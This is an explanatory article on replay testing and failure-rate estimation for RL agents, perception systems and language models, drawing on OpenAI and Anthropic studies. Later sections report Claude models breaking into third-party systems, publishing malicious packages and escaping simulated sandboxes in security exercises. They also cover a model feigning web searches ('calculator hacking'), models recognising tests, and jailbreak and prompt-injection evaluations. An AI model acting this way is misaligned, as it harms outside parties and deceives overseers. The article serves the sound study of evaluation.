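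To find a failure of the finished humanoid agent, the program draws 10,000 random poses, scores them all with the predictor, and runs the agent only from the pose with the highest score. If the agent stays upright, the program draws 10,000 new poses and tries again. Scoring a pose takes far less computation than simulating a run, so scoring more poses is worthwhile. The median number of runs needed to find a failure was 173 with 1,000 poses per run, 33 with 10,000, and 11 with 100,000.

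For the humanoid, the predictor finds the 32 most similar starting situations in the log and estimates the risk from how they turned out. An untried pose can therefore get a high risk estimate if similar poses caused falls. If a pose is unlike anything in the log, the predictor raises its estimate.

The search can work with inaccurate probabilities as long as they rank starting situations correctly. Suppose the true failure probability is g(x)h(θ), where g is the difficulty of the starting situation x and h is the weakness of the agent θ. If an early agent fails 1,000 times as often as the finished one but in the same kinds of pose, the same number of runs provides 1,000 times as many failures from which to learn g. A bad estimate of h for the finished agent multiplies every score by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change.

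Past failures help find new ones only if the finished agent fails in ways related to how its predecessors failed. Both the predictor and the replay test could miss a completely new weakness that developed late in training.

Finding a humanoid failure took about six minutes with the predictor, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, compared with 77 hours of random testing. Finding a driving failure took about one minute, plus five minutes of training, compared with 2.7 hours of random testing.

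### Turning a biased search into a failure rate

A tester who runs an agent mostly from dangerous situations will see far more failures than a user would. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each failure a weight. Let p(x) be the probability that situation x comes up in ordinary use and q(x) the probability that the tester chooses it. After n runs, the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) × (w(x₁)c₁ + … + w(xₙ)cₙ), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x),

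and cₜ is 1 if run t failed and 0 if it passed. A situation that the tester chooses 50 times as often as it would normally occur has a weight of 1/50, so on average the estimate equals the true rate.

Suppose hard poses make up 1% of ordinary starts, but the tester uses them for half of 1,000 runs. Each run from a hard pose gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If five of those 500 runs fail and no others do, the estimated failure rate for ordinary starts is 5 × 0.02/1,000, or one in 10,000. Plain random testing would take an average of 10,000 runs to produce one failure.

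The correction requires q(x) to be above zero wherever the agent can fail. A replay test doesn't meet this requirement because it only runs the inputs on its list, so weighting can't turn its results into an overall failure rate.

Uesato and colleagues proved that the estimate is most precise when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x). This choice minimizes the sum of p(x)²f(x)/q(x) over all situations, and the estimate's variance depends on that sum. If two situations are equally common but one is 100 times as likely to cause a failure, that one gets ten times as many tests. To sample this way, the program draws an ordinary starting situation and keeps it with probability √f(x), repeating until it keeps one. The researchers use the predictor's estimate for f, so a poor predictor makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as its estimate is never zero where failures can happen.

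They then counted how many runs each method needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, 95% of the time. The predictor cut the number from 11,000 to 750 for driving (14-fold) and from 510,000 to 15,000 for the humanoid (34-fold). These reductions are much smaller than the ones for finding a single failure, because a good estimate has to cover all the ways the agent fails.

The main danger is a predictor that badly underestimates some risks. In the example above, every easy pose has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. One unexpected failure from an easy pose would add about 0.002 to the estimate, making it about 21 times as large. If such failures are possible but none happens to occur, the estimate will be too low and the results won't show it. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running an ordinary random test with the same number of runs, and using that test's result if it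 finds several failures. This at most doubles the number of runs.

A good estimate also helps developers choose which agent to release. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent saved at different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those versions. The predictor-based method selected a version that failed less than a third as often as the one chosen after random testing. Taking the latest version wasn't enough, because reliability rose and fell during training.

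### Replaying recorded drives

Developers of automated vehicles record data from a car's cameras and other sensors, then run new versions of the software on the recordings. Every version gets the same footage, including rare events that would be dangerous to stage. But the recording doesn't change in response to the software, so if a new version would have braked earlier, the footage continues as if it hadn't. This kind of replay therefore mainly tests perception (whether the software detects pedestrians, vehicles and signs) rather than how the car drives.

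Scoring the results normally requires someone to draw a box around every object in every frame. Ansys Advantage (2020), the magazine of the engineering software company Ansys, reports that this takes about 800 hours of work per hour of footage. At that rate, one person working full time would need about 40 years to label 100 hours of driving. Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan, in *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, say that the work involved keeps hand-labelled test collections small, and that tests in simulated worlds are less valid because simulations differ from reality.

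Slightly altering the footage can reveal weaknesses without labels. In *Putting Image Manipulations in Context*, Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2018) tested several person detectors on images with blur, haze and other common distortions. They used depth information from a pair of cameras to make the haze and poor focus more realistic. In some cases, changes that people could barely see made the detectors' performance collapse.

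A detector gives each possible person a strength between 0 and 1, and the developer sets a threshold above which the detection counts. Lowering the threshold catches weaker detections but also causes more false alarms. A blog post announcing the paper shows the images where moderate blur and haze hurt one detector's performance most. To keep detecting the person in these images, developers would have to lower the threshold so far that the detector produced 1,000 to 100,000 times as many false alarms per image. For example, one false alarm in 10,000 images would become at least one in ten. These are the most extreme examples, so the typical loss was smaller.

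Two of the researchers, Michael Wagner and Philip Koopman, also founded Edge Case Research, which developed a commercial tool called Hologram. Hologram runs the perception software on recorded footage, runs it again on a slightly altered copy, and compares the detections frame by frame. MfgRobots' *Unlocking AI Value with Unlabeled Data* describes the alteration as subtle noise, while Ansys Advantage mentions blurring and sharpening. Hologram marks weak detections in orange and missed objects in red, so analysts can skip most of the footage. They might notice that the software keeps losing stop signs in front of leafy trees. Ansys sells the technology under its own name, and its product page, *SCADE Vision*, describes the same method of running the software twice on unlabelled recordings.

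Comparing two runs shows whether the detections are stable but not whether they are correct. Ansys Advantage describes a system that failed to detect a construction worker in a neon yellow vest because its training data contained no such vests. If a detector misses the worker in both runs, the comparison shows no difference. Comparing neighbouring frames helps with objects that flicker in and out of detection, but not with objects that the software never detects.

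Altered copies of a recorded drive also shouldn't count as separate drives. Fierce Electronics' *Collaborators Hit The Gas On Autonomous Vehicle Safety* reports that Hologram can turn each recorded scenario into a million realistic ones. Like tests on many noisy copies of one image, tests on these variants show little about how a network would perform on other streets.

Developers can use the weaknesses they find to choose new training data. *Unsupervised Hard Example Mining from Videos for Improved Object Detection* (2018) mines hard examples from video to improve object detectors. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* describes how the company uses rare driving situations for targeted training. It says that simply collecting more data brings diminishing returns, because most recordings show ordinary driving. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*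 (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) still describes driver-assistance networks as highly sensitive to noise and changes in lighting.

### Errors introduced by updates

A new model can be more accurate than the old one and still fail on inputs that the old one handled. Yan, Xiong and colleagues call these failures negative flips in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020). The negative flip rate is the share of all test inputs that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. They compared two ResNet-152 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate on ImageNet, but on 10.4% of the images only one of them was right. Replacing either network with the other would therefore introduce errors on about 5.2% of the images and correct errors on just as many.

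The table shows several kinds of update, with all figures as percentages of the test images. The "newly fixed" column can be calculated from the other three.

| Update | Old error | New error | Newly broken | Newly fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 trained again | 30.2 | 30.3 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | 30.2 | 25.9 | 4.9 | 9.3 |
| ResNet-18 to DenseNet-161 | 30.2 | 22.9 | 4.0 | 11.4 |
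| Twice as many training images | 28.6 | 23.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |
| 500 classes to 1,000 | 19.3 | 23.7 | 8.1 | 3.7 |

Moving from ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50 introduced about one new error for every two it fixed. Starting from the old network's weights instead of training from scratch didn't prevent new errors.

These figures also show how well replay works when the stored cases stay out of training. If a tester had saved every image that the first ResNet-18 got wrong and replayed them on the retrained network, the retrained network would fail on 79% of them, compared with 9% of the images that the first network got right. The replay would find 79% of the retrained network's errors and miss the other 21%, which are on images that the first network got right. By contrast, the humanoid agents, which had trained on their stored cases, typically passed thousands before failing one. Training on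 the cases is probably an important reason for this difference, but it may not be the only one, because the tasks are also very different.

Replaying only the old model's failures cannot reveal negative flips, which are inputs that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. To catch them, a tester also has to rerun inputs that the old model passed, as software engineers do in regression testing.

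Yan and colleagues also reduced negative flips during training. Their method, focal distillation, penalises the new network for giving different outputs from the old one, with a penalty six times as heavy on images that the old network classified correctly. When they retrained ResNet-18 this way, negative flips fell from 6.4% to 2.4%, while overall error rose from 30.3% to 30.5%. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks, in both the old system and the new one, reduced negative flips to 1.7%, but running 16 networks takes too much computation for most large systems. Copying the old network would eliminate negative flips but leave all of its errors uncorrected.

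Researchers are still working on the problem, as in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025). An update can also make a model less robust on inputs that it still gets right when they are unaltered. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) calls these cases robustness negative flips. Rerunning only the original inputs wouldn't reveal them, so a tester should also save altered copies that the old model handled correctly and rerun those after each update.

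## Do results on replayed hard inputs predict how a model will behave in use?

Results on replayed hard inputs are a poor guide to how often a model will fail in use. The stored inputs come mostly from areas where an older model was weak, so a new model can do much better on them and still fail more often overall. A replay test is much more useful for checking whether a known failure still occurs.

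### How selection distorts a replay score

Suppose a language model answers a million prompts. It picks its words partly at random, so it may fail on a prompt once and succeed the next time. It fails half the time on the 1% of prompts that are hard and 0.1% of the time on the rest. In one pass, it fails on about 5,000 of the 10,000 hard prompts and 990 of the 990,000 ordinary ones. A tester saves these 5,990 prompts as a replay set.

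The tester then reruns the same model on the replay set without changing anything. This time it fails on about 2,500 of the hard prompts and one of the ordinary ones, or 42% of the set, down from 100%. The rate falls because many prompts are in the set only through bad luck on the first run, which doesn't repeat. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A developer who had made a useless change between the two runs might easily believe it had worked. The right comparison for a new model is therefore the old model's 42% on a fresh rerun, not its original 100%.

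Even a fair comparison on the replay set can favor the model that fails more often in use. Suppose the developers train a new model that fails on 10% of hard prompts and 1% of ordinary ones.

| Model | Hard prompts | Ordinary prompts | Replay set | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | 0.1% | 42% | 0.60% |
| New | 10% | 1% | 8.5% | 1.09% |

The failure rate on the replay set falls to a fifth of what it was, while the failure rate on all prompts nearly doubles. Hard prompts largely determine the replay score because they make up 83% of the replay set, though they are only 1% of all prompts. The new model would fail 10,900 times in the full million, and 9,900 of those failures would be on ordinary prompts. The replay set contains only 990 ordinary prompts. A random sample of 10,000 prompts would show the increase, with about 60 failures for the old model and 109 for the new one.

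Dividing the replay score by a fixed number doesn't help, because the ratio of a model's failure rate on the replay set to its overall rate can differ between models. Here it is 70 for the old model and only about 8 for the new one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a safety report published with a new model, divides a score this way. One of its tests checks whether answers change in stereotyped ways with the user's name. The test uses more than 600 prompts that produced a lot of bias in GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model. OpenAI considers these prompts about ten times harder than ordinary traffic, so it divides the score by 10. Dividing every model's score by 10 leaves their order unchanged, but the resulting rate is right only if the factor of ten still holds for GPT-5.4.

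### Hard prompts and ordinary conversations at OpenAI

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study OpenAI published in June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how well two methods predicted changes in the behaviour of ChatGPT's models.

One replay test runs a new model on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a collection of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI reports the results in its system cards and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

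The other method, deployment simulation, replays ordinary stored conversations. Williams and colleagues picked user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, after removing identifying details. They kept each conversation up to that message and replaced the old model's answer with one from the new model. Another language model then checked the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of tools. Once the new model was in use, they ran the same checks on its real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

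The Challenging Prompts cover nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, which gives 27 comparisons over three updates. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The Challenging Prompts predicted the direction correctly in 7 of the 13, about as often as chance, and the simulation did so in 12. For the 14 smaller changes, the Challenging Prompts were right in 9 and the simulation in 8, so neither method was much better than chance.

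The table shows five of the larger changes. Figures for real use and the simulation are failures per 100,000 answers, and those for the Challenging Prompts are percentages.

| Update | Misbehaviour | Real use | Challenging Prompts | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to 5.1 | Hate | 11.4 → 38.0 | 11.7 → 15.9 | 12.2 → 20.2 |
| GPT-5 to 5.1 | Help with violent crime | 35.2 → 19.7 | 1.8 → 4.1 | 26.1 → 14.3 |
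| GPT-5.1 to 5.2 | Sexual content | 53.0 → 88.7 | 6.6 → 3.9 | 56.2 → 37.8 |
| GPT-5.2 to 5.4 | Help with violent crime | 24.9 → 15.9 | 2.1 → 2.9 | 26.2 → 15.9 |
| GPT-5.2 to 5.4 | Extremism | 0.8 → 4.6 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.8 → 1.3 |

In the second row, the failure rate on hard prompts more than doubled while the real rate fell by almost half. This is the reverse of the invented example, where the replay score improved but the overall rate got worse. Failure rates on the hard prompts were also much higher than the real rates, and the ratio varied. For help with violent crime, GPT-5's failure rate on hard prompts was about 50 times its real rate, and GPT-5.1's was about 200 times its real rate.

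The simulation's advantage of 12 correct predictions to 7 rests on few cases. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses concern extremism, where no model failed on any of the stored prompts, so the test couldn't predict a direction. A larger or newer collection might fix this weakness. Without extremism, the Challenging Prompts were right in 7 of 10 cases and the simulation in 9 of 10. Both of the simulation's extra successes were on help with violent crime.

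Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, which could make some evaluations misleading. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated conversations, and at least 98.9% of transcripts in each group of conventional evaluations. But the Challenging Prompts also come from real conversations, so their poor predictions more likely result from how OpenAI selected them.

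### How accurate were the forecasts?

The simulation also forecasts each failure rate directly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast off by that factor would be 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

However, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared the simulation's forecasts with a forecast of no change, which reused the rates they had measured for GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better on the measure they had chosen in advance. It was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. Developers can't know before a release which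 rates will change a lot, so they can't use the simulation only for those. The same caution applies to the result of 12 out of 13. Still, the simulation can often show that a failure is about to become more common, which a forecast of no change can never do.

The simulation's worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The predicted rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. The simulation also predicted a fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate rose.

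To find the cause, Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 in the simulator on messages from its own real conversations. The users' messages were now the same, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulator. Most of the largest errors remained. With a perfect simulator, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a difference between the simulator's software and the version used in ChatGPT, and they have since fixed it. If they are right, old conversations were a reasonable stand-in for new ones, at least over a few months and among similar models.

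Even so, the mix of conversations matters. Failure rates often varied more from week to week for a single model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI also adjusted the models' instructions during this time. The study also leaves out business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

#### Why keep the hard prompts?

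OpenAI doesn't expect the simulation to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs in 1 in 200,000 messages has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 200,000. If a sample of that size contains no failures, the rule of three rules out only rates above 3 in 200,000, with 95% confidence. At ChatGPT's reported 2.5 billion messages a day, a 1 in 200,000 failure would happen 12,500 times daily.

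Williams and colleagues therefore want to keep hard prompts and other targeted tests for failures that are rare but severe. In their example, a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, so a simulation of a million has only about a 10% chance of including it. A tester who suspects the danger can instead write prompts that provoke it. The researchers also suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, much as Uesato and colleagues did with their simulated agents. This sampling would still miss failures that arise only when people use a new model in ways that the old conversations don't contain.

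Ordinary conversations are better than past failures for finding new kinds of failure. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so no collection of past failures could have been built around it. When Williams and colleagues later ran their automatic search on a simulation of GPT-5.1's release, it found the behaviour. But calculator hacking was fairly common, and it is the only new failure they know of in the traffic they studied, so the result doesn't show how well the search would find rarer ones.

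#### Can outsiders run the same test?

Only the developer has access to users' private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They replayed about 100,000 of them with recent OpenAI models. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the estimated failure rates were on average within a factor of about three of the real rates. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations.

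A random sample of ordinary conversations can still be informative when it is two or three years old. But the errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tool use and longer tasks. People rarely used chatbots for such work when WildChat was collected, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two messages from the user.

### Rebuilding an incident

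Some failures are so serious that developers want to test for them even if they are rare. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security exercises mistakenly connected to the internet. To see whether newer models would do the same, Anthropic replayed the recorded transcripts and rebuilt the situation in a simulation.

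Anthropic replayed three transcripts up to just before the model took harmful actions, then had various models choose the next step. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, avoided the harmful actions in about 23% of reruns of its own transcript, so even the unchanged model didn't always repeat its failure. Claude Opus 5, a newer model, avoided them every time on that transcript, about half the time on another, and almost never on the third, so an average across the three would mean very little.

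A model's good behaviour in a recorded run can also be due to luck. In one incident, an internal research model realised it was attacking a real company and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped in only about 5.5% of the runs.

Anthropic warns that these replays may not show how the newer models would act on their own. Each model had to continue from another model's actions, which it might never have taken itself. Most of the replays also covered only one step, so a model that didn't attack in that step could still have attacked in the next.

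The reconstruction lets each model act from the beginning. Anthropic gave the models a hacking exercise whose only solution lay on a simulated internet, outside the systems they were allowed to attack. It counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system or publishing a malicious software package. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31%, and Claude Mythos 5.1, another newer model, in 33%.

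The newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but this isn't clear evidence of general progress. Five other Claude models, most of them older, scored between 12% and 39%, so the newer ones are in the usual range and Mythos 5 is the exception. Mythos 5's incident also helped inspire the scenario, and a test built around one model's failure is likely to make that model look worse than others.

The rates are even harder to interpret. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model's written reasoning correctly treated the situation as at least partly fake. In the real incident, Mythos 5 mistakenly wrote that it was in a simulation. The reconstruction alone can't show how often the newer models would make that mistake on the real internet. The program that ran the exercise was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates, and Anthropic doesn't know how often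 users create such conditions.

Results also varied between reconstructions, so a model's rate in one was a poor guide to its rate in another. In another set of tests, models could finish ordinary programming tasks only by probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox, a closed-off area meant to contain them. Mythos 5 tried this in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, 70%, although it had scored only 27% in the hacking exercise.

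Anthropic has added these scenarios to its standard pre-release tests. Its earlier tests did not include a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet.

### Test sets filtered against particular models

Some test sets are built only from inputs that models have already gotten wrong. ImageNet-A, a 2019 collection of photographs, includes only pictures that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 set of expert-level questions, excludes questions that leading language models of the time could answer. This filtering keeps a test from being too easy, but it also makes the models used as filters look worse than they are.

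This effect can be large. Yan and colleagues' two ResNet-18 networks were almost equally accurate overall, but on a test set of only the images the first network got wrong, the first would score 0% and the second 21%. Someone who saw only these scores would think the second network was much better.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test with the same problem. It measures how often models refuse jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Other AI models wrote these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. Two of those earlier models refused less often than Astra, which OpenAI says is to be expected. Astra may well be harder to jailbreak, but this test exaggerates the difference.

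Half of the prompts came from an attacking model whose output OpenAI hadn't used in training. These prompts are a good check on whether Astra merely learned to recognise familiar attacks, but they don't remove the bias against the older models. A fairer comparison uses attackers that adapt to the model under test, because each model then faces attacks fitted to its own weaknesses. OpenAI also ran such a test, and Astra again did better than earlier models.

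Comparisons on a fixed set are safest between models that played no part in the filtering. Even then, the scores measure performance on questions that certain older models found hard, and these may be a small and unusual share of what people ask.

### Training on the replay set

The quickest way for developers to fix the failures they have collected is to train on them. Suppose the old model from the first example memorises correct answers to all 5,990 stored prompts and learns nothing else. Its failure rate falls to zero on the replay set and from 0.60% to about 0.35% on the original million prompts, but stays at 0.60% on a million new prompts of the same kinds.

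Real training usually teaches a model more than that, but a replay score can't show how much more. The same problem arises when the test cases are new but very similar to the training cases. The GPT-5.4 system card reports a test of resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or other material that the model reads. OpenAI took the test cases from the same data as the training cases and says the results don't show how well the model would resist new attacks.

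Testing a model on situations it was not trained on gives better evidence of general improvement than testing it on its training tasks. Anthropic did this when it studied "biased reasoning", its term for a model's habit of arguing away evidence or rules that stand in the way of its task. It trained a version of Mythos 5 with more tasks that teach a model to respect limits, including some that reward only accepting failure. It then ran that version and the released one in simulated scenarios separate from the training tasks, and graded their reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The version with the extra training averaged 2.8, and the released model averaged 4.1. This is evidence of a general improvement, though both the training and test scenarios were artificial.

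### Reusing the same test set

Keeping a replay set out of training doesn't fully protect it. If developers try many versions of a model and keep the one with the best score, they will tend to pick a version that did well on those particular inputs by chance.

Suppose the post office trains four equally good digit readers, each with a true accuracy of 82% on the kind of digit the office has saved. On a set of 50 digits, chance moves each score up or down by about 5.4 percentage points (one standard deviation). The best of four such scores is on average about 1.03 standard deviations too high, so the winner will seem about 88% accurate, an overestimate known as the winner's curse. In practice the overestimate is somewhat smaller, because similar networks tend to misread the same digits.

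Replay results can become less predictive when developers use the same set for many rounds of changes. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested this with small language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions and kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions in the set, the final score on it was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 separate questions. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points higher.

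Part of this error was already there after the first round, when scores on 16 questions overstated the benefit of accepted changes by an average of 9.1 points. In rounds 11 to 20, the total overstatement was 13.6 points. Most of the changes proposed after the first round were harmful, so a developer who trusted the scores on the small set could easily have accepted some that made the model worse.

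Reusing a test set does much less damage when the set is large. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model adjust a program that predicts forest types, over 200 rounds with up to eight proposals each. They tested every proposal on the same 2,000 examples and kept the best one if it seemed better than the current program. Of about 390 accepted changes, 75 brought no real improvement on separate data. Still, the final program was 7.0 points more accurate than the original, and accuracy on the reused examples overstated this gain by only 0.4 points. Sun and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which reuse caused less overfitting than the theoretical worst case.

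Replay sets are often closer in size to Hu and Tang's small sets, since serious failures are rare and hard to collect. One way to limit the damage is to give the model less information about the results. Sun and colleagues' own method showed the model only whether a change had been accepted, and it required stronger evidence as the search went on. It accepted no false improvements in 30 runs, and the final program was just as accurate.

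Another option is to set aside some cases and never use them to choose between versions. Hu and Tang found that scoring the original and final versions on 64 questions set aside this way removed the bias on average, although a single estimate of the improvement was still typically off by about 6 points.
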